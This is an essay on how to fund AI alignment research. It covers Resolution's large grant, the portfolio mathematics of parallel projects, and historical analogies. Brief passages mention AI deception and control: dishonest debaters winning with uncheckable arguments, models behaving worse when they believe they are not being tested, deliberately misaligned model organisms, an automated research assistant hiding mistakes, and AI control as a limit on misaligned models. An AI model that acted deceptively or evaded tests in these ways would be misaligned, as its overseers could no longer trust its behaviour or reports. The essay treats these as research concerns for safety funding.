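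Resolution describes the grant as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The base alone, about £81 million, is as large as the entire budget of the £80 million funder. Berger called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). At the Alignment Project's average per project, the full $160 million would have paid for about 265 projects. In early 2025, Fox put alignment spending worldwide at $400 million at most. If Resolution spends the full grant over three years, it will spend about $53 million a year, or 13% of that figure.

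Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. That was enough time to check the founders' records and budget, but it left little time for outside scientists to examine the plan. But the Japanese ministry studied its options for three years and still chose badly. A quick decision is easier to defend if the funder can change its mind later, and Coefficient Giving kept some room to do so by holding back a third of the money.

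Resolution's public conditions concern hiring and computing rather than what the research finds. An organisation could hire eighty excellent people to pursue a mistaken idea and still meet them. The conditions are still useful, because a hiring problem will show up within a year and a mistaken idea may not.

### What Resolution is betting on

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Irving divided the bet into three parts:

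1. Labs do hardly any theoretical alignment research, so a large theory group would add something different.
2. AI systems can do a growing share of the work, if somebody pays for enough computing power.
3. Theory should be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof.

The first part rests on Irving's expectation that once AI systems pass human ability, evidence from today's models will become a poor guide to their behaviour. He bases this partly on his work at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model trained mostly to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions inoffensively but would write horrible poems about racism. He also gives an example from the board game Go, where a model that trains only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong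 one. A human supervising the training of a superintelligent system could be like the weak opponent.

Many people at the labs are more optimistic. Irving says that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed with him in 2018 or 2019 and expected good behaviour in training to carry over as models grew. Sparrow was a much weaker model than today's, and better models may generalise better. Irving accepts this possibility but thinks the labs rely on it too heavily.

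Resolution's alternative is to build a very simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system and work out whether a training method would keep it safe. One possible result is a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training runs for long enough on enough data. Resolution hopes to prove this under certain assumptions about training, then change how developers train models so that the assumptions are closer to the truth. It doesn't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

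Theory can also expose obstacles. In experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, human debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. When the honest debater said there must be a mistake somewhere, the dishonest one could ask where it was. Irving says that the same problem could affect any method in which models help to supervise models, and that nobody has a good solution.

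By his account, the labs' plans mostly combine training a model to have a good character, having models help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work. But Resolution's founders argue that safety research at labs "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Experiments have worked well in machine learning for decades, so lab researchers have had little reason to try anything else, and urgent problems with current models draw away those who might try other approaches.

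The claim is partly right. Only two of the 80 company papers in the 2024 count were on safety by design. But the labs differ from one another. Irving himself describes Anthropic as trying to give its models a unified character with a few firm rules, and OpenAI as relying on a larger set of rules and more deference to people. Resolution, like any applicant, also benefits if funders believe its direction is neglected.

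### Several directions in one organisation

Resolution calls itself a portfolio because its founders don't know which approach will work. Its first areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, philosophy, complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs), personas (sets of traits that tend to appear together in a model's behaviour) and agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason). Each research director will have a good deal of freedom over topics, hiring and team culture, and all will report to Irving.

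80,000 Hours asked Irving whether he would put everything into one area if time became very short. He said no, for three reasons. Each extra pound spent on computing for one area usually brings less than the one before. Even a week before somebody trains a superintelligent model, people may still disagree about how much time is left. And researchers need to know that they won't suddenly lose their jobs because the leadership has chosen a different area.

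This makes Resolution much less dependent on one method than the Fifth Generation project was. But its areas rest on some of the same assumptions, including that theory can influence how labs train models within a few years. If that assumption is wrong, most of the areas will fail, even if their mathematics differs.

It also matters whether the areas are alternatives or parts of one solution. Resolution says that success in any of its bets would increase confidence, but Irving's own favourite was a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight, each filling gaps in the others. If three independent areas each have a 40% chance of success, there is a 78% chance that at least one succeeds but only a 6% chance that all three do. The founders hope that combining partial successes will be enough, which would put the odds between those two figures.

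Irving also says that a few people can make real progress in an area, so the main reason to fund one big organisation is that its researchers can share tools, computing power and ideas. A funder who doubts that AI systems can do much of the research has little reason to prefer one group of eighty to eight groups of ten.

### Objections to the bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about misaligned AI for more than twenty years, debated Irving in August 2026. Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", according to *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026). If Yudkowsky is right, Resolution will not solve the problem at any budget, and a funder who wants to reduce the danger should look for ways to stop or slow AI development.

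Irving indicated strong disagreement. He gives some reasons in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Alignment research is at most about 25 years old, and for most of that time very few people worked on it, so fairly simple discoveries may remain. The target may also be easier to hit than it looks. If a roughly well-behaved model helps train a slightly better one, developers only have to get close enough for the process to correct itself. Irving admits that "we're not going to make it" if they have to hit a very precise target.

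He also thinks that failure would be useful if it revealed a clear obstacle. Complexity theorists celebrate proofs that a whole family of methods can't solve a problem, and a similar proof about a lab's training method might persuade the lab to change it or governments to slow development down. This is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky, but it makes the grant harder to judge. If both successes and obstacles count as results, the funder needs another way to recognise failure. It could ask whether anyone at a lab has changed a method or run a new experiment because of what Resolution found.

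Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, also doubts that any one method is enough. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the answer as they take over more of the research. His view supports Resolution's range of methods and its interest in automation, but it doesn't settle whether one organisation should do all of this work.

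Some doubts about automation come from Resolution itself. Irving co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, and the founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time. AI systems can already prove difficult theorems, so that part of the bet looks sound, but checking a proof by computer doesn't show whether its definitions capture anything that matters for safety. Irving also points out that mistakes in making AI more capable tend to produce a weak model, which developers notice and fix, while a mistake in alignment may produce a model that seems fine until it does serious harm.

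A more practical objection is that Resolution may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could start other groups, as its founders admit. It pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need much training, so it may also reduce opportunities for newcomers. The AI Security Institute has already lost several of its alignment researchers and its chief scientist, Irving, although he says he left for family reasons. He also says the institute finds senior people much harder to hire than junior ones. The grant therefore adds less research than Resolution's headcount suggests. Resolution plans to publish quickly and has a small budget for grants to others, which should offset part of the loss.

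The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is also working in this direction. It wants to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secret communication, starting with precise definitions and then designing systems with guarantees that others can analyse. A funder who believes in formal methods could support both groups and compare their progress.

Resolution has had its grant for only about five months, which is too short a time to judge the research.

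### When a concentrated bet is defensible

The table lists conditions a funder can check before putting a large share of its money into one technical bet, and a warning sign to look for afterwards.

| Condition before funding | Early sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Half the money would buy much less than half the result | Teams rarely use each other's findings or the shared tools |
| A small version has already worked, or a well-tested theory says the large one should | The first demonstration keeps slipping |
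| The leaders are free to change the method | The plan stays the same after a cheaper method overtakes it |
| Other groups in the field can carry on without the money or the people | Rival groups lose senior staff and can't replace them |
| People with no stake in the project can judge its progress | The leaders choose their own reviewers, or every outcome counts as a success |
| Part of the money depends on research findings | The organisation meets its hiring targets but nobody outside uses its work |

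Resolution does best on the third condition, since its directors can change topics and it is still inviting people to propose new ones. There is some evidence that it meets the second, because its founders had already worked together on learning theory and oversight, but nobody has yet used such theory to align a frontier model. It looks weakest on the first and last conditions.

Resolution also already has a grant, and another £10 million from the £80 million funder would add less than 10% to its budget. If its automated research goes well, its founders expect to raise at least ten times their original target of $100 million to $150 million. The same £10 million could pay for a group of ten to test a different belief, for example that good behaviour does carry over to stronger models and that researchers can measure how far. If the funder wants to make a large bet of its own, it could commit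 £5 million to a first demonstration and hold back another £15 million until outside researchers have tried to break it.

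## Sizing a portfolio of parallel approaches

A funder that doesn't want to stake most of its money on one organisation can back parallel approaches, meaning different attempts at the same problem funded at the same time. If each attempt costs £5 million, the £80 million funder can pay for sixteen. Whether it should pay for that many depends on how likely each one is to succeed and what success would be worth. It depends even more on whether they would all fail for the same reason.

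### If the projects are independent

Suppose each project has a 10% chance of solving some alignment problem, a solution is worth £1 billion, and a second solution to the same problem adds nothing. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Suppose also that the projects are independent, so one project's failure doesn't change the odds for the rest.

One project fails 90% of the time, and two both fail 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If each project succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n projects succeeds is:

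1 − (1 − p)^n

For sixteen projects, that comes to 81%. Each extra project adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail. If V is the value of a solution and c is the cost of a project, the nth project is worth funding while:

V × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) ≥ c

The first project is worth £100 million in expectation. The 29th is worth £5.2 million, just above its £5 million cost, and the 30th only £4.7 million. So 29 projects are worth funding, at a total cost of £145 million, and together they have a 95% chance of producing a solution. The £80 million funder can afford only 16. The sixteenth is still worth about £21 million, so on these numbers the funder should look for partners to pay for more.

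### If they share an assumption

Research projects are rarely independent. Sixteen interpretability teams may each use a different tool, but they all share the assumption that large models can be understood, and they all fail if it is false.

Let q be the probability that the assumption is true, and suppose it is 30%. Each project still has a 10% chance overall. Since it can succeed only if the assumption is true, its chance in that case must be p/q, or one in three. The chance of at least one success is now:

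q × [1 − (1 − p/q)^n]

The nth project is worth funding while V × p × (1 − p/q)^(n−1) ≥ c. The first is worth £100 million, as before, but each later project is worth two-thirds as much as the previous one. The eighth is worth £5.9 million and the ninth £3.9 million, so the funder should stop at eight. Eight projects give the funder a 29% chance of success, and adding more cannot raise it above 30%.

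The number of projects worth funding falls from 29 to 8 because each failure is now evidence against the assumption they share. After eight failures, the chance that the assumption is true has dropped from 30% to less than 2%, so a ninth project is hardly worth funding.

The table shows how the number of projects worth funding and the resulting chance of success change with the inputs. Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

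| Inputs | Independent projects | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, q = 30%, V = £1 billion | 29 (95%) | 8 (29%) |
| p = 5% | 45 (90%) | 13 (27%) |
| p = 20% | 17 (98%) | 4 (30%) |
| q = 20% | 29 (95%) | 5 (19%) |
| q = 50% | 29 (95%) | 14 (48%) |
| V = £100 million | 7 (52%) | 2 (17%) |
| V = £10 billion | 51 (over 99%) | 14 (30%) |

A low chance of success is a reason to fund more projects, but only up to a point. If projects are independent and each has a 1% chance of success (p), the best number to fund is 69. If p is below 0.5%, even the first project's expected value is less than its £5 million cost, so the best number is zero. When the projects share an assumption, a tenfold increase in the value of success (V) raises the best number from 8 to 14 but adds only about one percentage point to the overall chance of success.

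### Dividing the money between assumptions

After funding eight projects that rely on one assumption, the funder has £40 million of its £80 million left. A ninth project on that assumption would be worth £3.9 million. The first project on a second, independent assumption that is also 30% likely to be true would be worth £71 million.

| Division of sixteen £5 million projects | Chance of at least one success |
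|---|---|
| 16 on one assumption | 30% |
| 8 on each of two | 49% |
| 4 on each of four | 67% |
| 2 on each of eight | 77% |
| 1 on each of sixteen | 81% |

Moving even a few projects to a new assumption also helps. If a funder has eight projects relying on each of two assumptions, moving one from each group to a third assumption raises its chance of success from 49% to 57%.

Splitting projects between two assumptions can help even when one is less plausible. Suppose one assumption is 50% likely to be true and the other 10%, and each project has a one in three chance of success if its assumption holds. If the funder backs sixteen projects on the likelier assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50%. If it backs twelve on that assumption and four on the other, the chance rises to 54%. The funder should put most of its projects on the likelier assumption, but it does slightly better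 with a few on the other.

### Why researchers bunch together

Researchers probably won't spread out like this on their own. Hopenhayn and Squintani showed how they can crowd into the same problem. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) showed that rivals working on the same problem also tend to choose methods that are too alike.

Suppose two teams both use the standard method, which has a 40% chance of working. If it works, both teams succeed, and each is equally likely to finish first and collect the prize. So each has a 20% chance of winning. One team could switch to an unusual method that has only a 20% chance of working, independently of the standard one. The chance that somebody solves the problem would rise from 40% to 52%. But the switching team's chance of winning would fall to 16%, while its rival's would rise to 36%. Because the team ignores its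 rival's gain, it stays with the standard method.

Dasgupta and Maskin think this applies to universities as well as companies, because scientists compete for the credit of being first. They conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!" Mandler (2011) reaches a related result without assuming a race. Scientists who each choose the project with the highest expected value can end up making slight variations on existing work, even though new lines of research would produce more in the long run.

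Theoretical models disagree about whether competition produces too little variety in research. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society cares about similarity for its own sake. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, rivals would willingly spread out if unusual methods were as cheap and as promising as standard ones. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* describes a case of too much variety, in which firms rush to claim a path before their rivals. In the model of *The road not taken*, stronger competition increases variety and reduces duplication.

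An alignment team with an unusual method has fewer tools to borrow and fewer colleagues to recruit, and reviewers may not understand its work. These disadvantages make the bias Dasgupta and Maskin describe likely, though nobody has measured it. A funder that ranks proposals one at a time will reproduce the bias, since the ten best proposals may all depend on the same assumption.

### Cheap trials first

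A funder can start several approaches and stop paying for some of them later. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), a study for the US Air Force, recommended running several projects side by side in the early stages, when each is cheap. Nelson thought this suited projects that sought a large advance, where nobody knew which design was best and a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

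*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The Air Force develops a good design if it has found one and a poor one if it hasn't.

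| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Four at once | $96 million | 44 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes costs less in total, on average, than building one. The second adds $10 million but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three prototypes at once is the best of the parallel plans.

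Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. Scherer added it and found that it was cheaper but much slower. Building three at once costs about $10 million more and saves 19 months, so it is better if each month saved is worth more than roughly $540,000. A funder who expects very capable AI within a few years should put a high value on each month saved.

A funder can also run a batch of trials in parallel and start a second round only if they all fail. In one of Scherer's examples, each trial has a 1% chance of success. The most profitable single-round plan has 108 trials and a 66% chance of success. With two rounds, the best plan allows for up to 174 trials and raises the chance to 83%. Further rounds add little. Scherer also found that waiting makes more sense when researchers can learn from earlier failures.

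Alignment meets some of Nelson's conditions well. The advance sought is large, nobody knows which method is best, and a small study costs far less than a full programme. But alignment has no equivalent of a test flight. Tests with planted flaws can show that a method fails but can't confirm which method is best, so the funder should expect to keep funding several methods in the second round.

### Five routes to an atomic bomb

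The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the classic example of parallel research. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is extremely hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, a new element made in reactors. According to Scherer, the American authorities began with five methods of producing these materials, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, warned that dropping any method might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

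He had reason to worry. Scherer notes that the leaders changed their rankings of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they ranked centrifuges among the two best options, but they cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later because the machines proved too difficult. Poorer countries that wanted enriched uranium eventually came to favour centrifuges.

By the spring of 1944 the portfolio was in serious trouble. None of the uranium methods produced sufficiently enriched material. Plutonium was meant to be an independent backup, but the main plan for both materials relied on the same design, a gun-type bomb that fires one piece into another. When the first plutonium from a reactor arrived, its atoms turned out to split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have fizzled before the pieces met.

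The project recovered because its leaders had kept other options open and were willing to rearrange them. A small group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had been working on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. For uranium, the leaders revived thermal diffusion, a method they had earlier rejected, and gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant. They then used the separation methods, which they had treated as rivals, in sequence. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, a second method enriched it further, and a third completed the enrichment.

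Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel projects can combine approaches, move people between them and add new ones, as well as choose a winner. The formulas above omit these options and treat three partial successes as three failures, so they undervalue a portfolio whose parts might fit together. The uranium methods were unusually easy to combine because they all produced the same substance. Partial results in interpretability and learning theory may not combine as easily.

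The example is also limited because the project had almost unlimited money and is remembered because it worked. Ord (2022) cautions that the development of a world-changing technology depends partly on chance and might not go the same way twice. Economists at RAND, the research institute where Nelson worked, concluded that extra attempts lose value quickly after the third or fourth. That fits problems like Nelson's fighter, where each design has a 40% chance of being good and even a poor one eventually flies, but it is little guide to research where nearly every attempt fails. The bomb's designers could also test the implosion device in the desert before using it, much as aircraft designers can test-fly a plane.

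### Covid vaccines and correlated failure

The leaders of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines, aimed to back two vaccine candidates on each of four platforms, according to an article by Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn quoted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. A platform is an underlying technology that several vaccines can use, such as messenger RNA (mRNA).

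Economists were meanwhile working out how many candidates a country should support. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, advised governments to pay for factories before the trials had finished, and to do so for many vaccines at once. Their *Online Appendix Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) sets out the model. A candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels, and the probabilities from August 2020 were as follows:

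1. A vaccine against this virus is feasible at all: 90%.
2. The platform works: 80% for established platforms, 60% for RNA and 40% for DNA.
3. The subcategory within the platform works: 80%.
4. The candidate itself works and its makers can produce it at scale: from 14% before human trials to 50% in the final phase of trials.

A late-stage candidate on an established platform therefore had a 29% chance of success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5), and the equivalent RNA candidate had a 22% chance. With these figures, eight late-stage candidates in one established subcategory would have had a 57% chance of at least one success. Splitting the eight evenly across four platforms, three established and one RNA, would have raised that chance to 82%. No portfolio could exceed 90%, because all candidates share the 0.9 probability at the first level.

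The full model also includes deaths, economic losses and the number of doses each factory could make. For the United States, the best portfolio had 27 candidates. With half the budget it had 18 and still delivered 84% of the benefit, because the first few candidates add the most. When Ahuja and colleagues increased the correlation within subcategories, the best number rose to 30. In the simple formula it fell from 29 to 8, because a funder with only one assumption can't diversify, while a vaccine buyer can add candidates from other groups. The test doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, though, since the share of factory capacity that they expected to prove useful also rose, from 21% to 27%.

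Regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines in December 2020, BioCentury reports, so the first American successes came from a platform that the model had rated below the established ones. By January 2021 only one well-funded vaccine had definitely failed, the University of Queensland's, which caused false positives on HIV tests. Ahuja and colleagues had expected several such failures. They say they may have been lucky, or may have underestimated either the chance of success or the correlation between candidates. Correlation could explain a run of successes as well as a run of failures, because if the virus was an easy target, every candidate was more likely to work.

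Diversification therefore turned out not to be essential, but nobody could have known that in August 2020. The group estimated that following its advice in full would have let the United States finish vaccinating in March 2021 instead of July, with a further $167 billion in benefits. Governments bought less than the group advised, and group member Alex Tabarrok recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that the advice met with "sticker shock" everywhere.

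An alignment funder can borrow the model's levels of failure more safely than its numbers. Vaccine developers had historical success rates and could run trials with clear results. Extra vaccines also meant extra doses, whereas a second alignment method is worth less if the first already works. But the funder can still ask what would have to go wrong for all projects, one group of projects, or a single project to fail.

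### Grouping alignment research by what it assumes

The most general assumption in alignment is about how hard the problem is. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. Engineers improved the steam engine by trial and error. Apollo took an enormous planned effort and had to succeed with few chances to practise. P versus NP is a question about the limits of computation that mathematicians have been unable to answer for decades.

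Hubinger (2025), who leads alignment work at Anthropic, reproduces the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks the problem could well be as hard as Apollo, but is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. The faults researchers have found so far are ones they can see and correct, which is work at the steam-engine level. He argues that the harder task, supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, has barely begun. Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field is still working "on easy mode". A reader replying to Hubinger disagrees, arguing that today's models already provide evidence about the hard part, because they show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation.

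The difficulty of alignment affects where money is useful. If alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine, the labs will probably do most of the work themselves. If it is as hard as P versus NP, £80 million probably won't solve it. Suppose a funder puts the chances of steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP difficulty at 30%, 50% and 20%, and thinks its money would raise the chance of success by 2, 10 and 1 percentage points respectively. The total expected gain is 5.8 points, and 5 of them come from Apollo. The funder should then prefer projects that would help if alignment is as hard as Apollo. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes the claim about the labs and warns that companies and governments could fail even at the steam-engine level.

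The research directions within the scale depend on more specific beliefs. The grouping below is a judgement, and another funder might group them differently.

| Shared assumption | Work that depends on it | A sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in tests carries over to stronger systems | Human feedback, training a model's character, much evaluation | Models behave worse when they don't think they are in a test |
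| Flaws that researchers plant resemble flaws that arise naturally | Model organisms, and methods that researchers check on them | Methods that find planted flaws miss natural ones |
| People or trusted tools can understand a model's insides | Interpretability | Explanations get worse as models grow |
| Judging work is easier than doing it, with help | Scalable oversight, including debate | Help doesn't improve judges' accuracy on hard questions |
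| Mathematics can predict what training produces | Learning theory | Predictions fail even on small models |

Some research directions overlap more than you would expect from their names. Hubinger lists nine that he thinks are needed for the hard part of the problem. One is work on model organisms, which are models deliberately made to misbehave. He also wants to use them in three of the others, to develop interpretability, to learn how training generalises, and to check a training method in advance when nobody can reliably judge the final model. A funder that put £5 million into each of these four directions would be making correlated bets, because all four would lose much of their value if the flaws planted in model organisms turned out to be a poor guide to real ones. Interpretability would probably suffer least, since researchers can also apply it directly to ordinary models.

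AI control doesn't fit the table. It aims to limit the damage a misaligned model can do, and Hubinger describes it as a second layer of defence that allows more time for the other directions. It is valuable partly because it improves the other directions' chances of success, so a funder shouldn't count it as just another attempt at the same solution.

Automating research creates a newer shared assumption. If teams in all five groups have the same AI system do much of their research, they all assume it won't make or hide the same mistakes across their work. A funder could ask some teams to use a different developer's models or to check important results without AI.

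Every project also depends on the labs adopting whatever works in time, which is the equivalent of the vaccine model's first level. Four projects on each of four independent assumptions had a 67% chance of success. If that figure applies only when the labs adopt the result in time, and they have a 50% chance of doing so, the overall chance of success is 33%. It can't exceed 50% however the funder divides the research money. The funder may then gain more from work on adoption than from a seventeenth project.

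### When the probabilities are guesses

No one can say whether a project's chance of success is 10% or 1%, so it is fair to object to an answer as precise as 29. Even a well-informed researcher's estimates can change substantially. Hubinger once put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, at 5% to 10%, and two years later he put it at 1% to 5%.

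Planners have worked with worse information. When Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, asked his scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, they said within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He couldn't plan the factories properly, but he could still see that relying on one method was unwise.

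Some conclusions hold for any set of guesses. Compare sixteen projects on one assumption with eight on each of two that are independent and equally likely to be true. Let a be the chance that eight projects all fail even though their assumption is true. The split portfolio's advantage is then:

q × (1 − q) × (1 − a)²

This gain is never negative, so splitting is at least as good whatever p and q are. The gain is zero only if the assumption is certain to be true or certain to be false, or if the projects have no chance of success. With the earlier numbers, the gain is 19 percentage points.

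The result depends on the two assumptions being independent and on the funder finding equally good projects for both. A funder can investigate independence without estimating probabilities by asking each applicant what would be left of the project if a particular assumption were false, and counting how many answer "nothing". Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate how independent their projects are, so it helps to ask their rivals too.

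The funder can collect a range of estimates for these numbers and see which decisions change. If p could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, then on one assumption the number of projects worth funding falls from 13 to 4 as p rises, so 16 is too many throughout that range.

### When spreading makes every project too small

The formulas also assume that £5 million is enough for a real attempt. If a funder halves every grant to support 32 independent projects and each one's chance of success falls only from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at about 81%. But if half-sized projects are too small to work properly and each succeeds only 2% of the time, that chance drops to 48%. Dasgupta and Maskin make the same exception to their case for variety, arguing that society should fund just one project where large projects are sufficiently more productive than small ones.

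When an applicant asks for £10 million instead of £5 million, the funder can compare the larger project with two £5 million projects. If the two smaller projects are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%, so the larger project needs at least a 19% chance to be the better buy. If the smaller projects share an assumption that is 30% likely to be true, and each still has a 10% chance overall, their combined chance is only 17%, and the larger project needs only to match that. In a direction that already has several teams, a bigger grant to one of them may therefore do more good than a grant to another similar team. The case for separate teams is much stronger when they rely on different assumptions.

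Nelson's method avoids part of the problem, because the first grants can be small without making the later ones small. The £80 million funder could start with sixteen pilots of £1 million, four on each of four assumptions, and keep £64 million back. Suppose the pilots expose half of the approaches that can't work. About nine would remain, and each could receive around £7 million for the next stage. The pilots should vary in size, though, since theorists need less money than teams that run large models.

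## Paying for shared infrastructure

Many of those sixteen pilots would ask for the same things, such as chips, access to a strong model or software for running tests. The £80 million funder could buy these once and let every team use them. This would still mean picking winners, because no input is equally useful to every research direction. Funders often don't notice this because they can reuse the same inputs across directions. For example, chips bought for interpretability can run debate experiments if interpretability fails.

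### Why public inputs are rarely neutral

Economists who distrust industrial policy usually want governments to provide broad things that help every business, such as courts, stable money and open trade. Hausmann and Rodrik (2006), in *Doomed to Choose*, argue that this leaves out most of what businesses need from the state. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Businesses depend on many public inputs, and these are specific. A firm that exports fresh fish needs a cold store at the airport and inspectors whose certificates foreign buyers trust. A call centre needs reliable phone lines and labour laws that allow night shifts.
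2. Prices tell a company which private goods are scarce, but nothing similar tells a ministry which missing public input matters most.
3. The government can't afford to provide every input, and nobody could write the full list in advance.
4. So the government has to choose. If it builds the cold store, it has backed fish over call centres, whatever it calls the policy.

Hausmann (2008) argues in *The Other Hand* that finding the right mix of public inputs is as complex as finding the right mix of private goods.

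Hausmann and Rodrik point out that new industries tend to grow where they can reuse the inputs of old ones, so countries mostly move into products close to those they already make. Alignment researchers probably also favor work that can reuse existing tools. A student who finds good tools for interpretability and none for learning theory has a practical reason to choose interpretability, even if learning theory is more promising.

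Inputs still differ in how selective they are. Electricity favours some industries over others, but far less than a cold store does. In *Remaking Industrial Policy* (2024), Rodrik himself defines industrial policy as "we promote X but (implicitly) not Y" and excludes "horizontal" measures that barely affect the structure of the economy. A funder can therefore ask how strongly an input favours some kinds of research over others, and which kinds it favours.

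Funding shared inputs also gives teams less reason to exaggerate, an advantage that doesn't depend on neutrality. Brookings describes a model of the choice between public goods and targeted subsidies in which entrepreneurs may misrepresent the social value of their firms to get special treatment. A team that wants a £5 million grant has a strong incentive to exaggerate, but it has less to gain by overstating the case for a dataset that its rivals will also use.

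### What each input favours

The table gives a rough judgement of how the main inputs tilt alignment research.

| Input | Helps most | Helps least |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's internals | Interpretability | Formal verification, debate |
| Computing power | Large experiments, including work on model organisms | Theory done by hand |
| Proof software | Formal verification, some learning theory | Evaluation |
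| Benchmarks | Methods that produce a score | Questions nobody knows how to score |
| Training fellowships | Directions with many mentors | Directions with few or none |

Teams with equal access to shared infrastructure can use very different amounts of it. Suppose the funder buys £10 million of computing time and offers it to forty teams on the same terms. If ten experimental teams use all of it, the funder has in effect given them an average of £1 million each and the other thirty nothing. The funder may be happy with that result, but it should count the £10 million as spending on experiments when it calculates how its portfolio is divided.

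Benchmarks can bias a field's research even more strongly, because they affect what researchers try to achieve as well as what they can afford. Once a test exists, a team can show progress on it within months and cite the result in its next application, while a team still defining its problem has nothing comparable to show. Fellowships have a slower effect. Newcomers learn from whoever is available to teach them, so a training programme tends to reproduce the current mix of research directions.

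Infrastructure can still be worth funding. Proof software, for example, may be a cheap way for a funder who believes in formal methods to support them. But the funder would be wrong to treat that spending as neutral and then give formal methods another large grant in the belief that they had received nothing so far.

### Cheaper mice and new research topics

Shared inputs can be very good value. Some of the best evidence comes from the licensing of genetically engineered mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for research, known as Cre-lox and Onco. It wanted rights over later discoveries that scientists made with the mice, and few universities would agree to those terms. Developing a different mouse instead could delay a project by 18 months or more. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to let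 academics use both kinds of mice free of charge under a simple licence.

In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues treated these agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists who use a new kind of mouse normally cite the article that introduced it. In a 2009 draft of the study, they tracked citations to 130 articles about DuPont's mice and about 2,000 articles about other mice, whose availability didn't change. If citations to the first group rose relative to the second, that would suggest that easier access had led to more research.

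Citations to the articles on DuPont's mice rose by 30%, with an increase of 22% in the early years and 43% later. Most of the increase came from senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse before. Their citations rose by 38%, while the rise among previous users was too small to distinguish from zero. The citing papers also had 26% more new keywords, a sign that scientists were using the mice to study different things. The published version also found that scientists didn't create fewer new mice, which was the obvious concern about making them free.

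Before the agreements, Cre-lox mice were hard to get at all. When they became easier to get, citations in basic research journals more than doubled. Scientists could already get Onco mice from a nonprofit supplier, but using them violated DuPont's licence terms. The Onco agreement raised citations in applied journals by 57% and had no clear effect on citations in basic ones. The sample included only 28 Cre-lox mice, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is plausible.

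Outside researchers face similar barriers to studying AI models. Most can send questions to a frontier lab's best model but can't examine its internals. Others may get closer access on terms that let the lab review their findings before publication. If the evidence from mice carries over, opening up the internals would help basic research most, while better terms would do more to help people turn known methods into usable tools.

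The NIH negotiated with DuPont for this access rather than buying it. A government could ask labs for a short standard agreement covering a whole university, which might cost it little more than lawyers' time. Labs have a better reason to refuse than DuPont had, though, because a stolen AI model could help someone plan a cyberattack. They would probably want security checks, which would add to the cost.

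### Keeping and checking research materials

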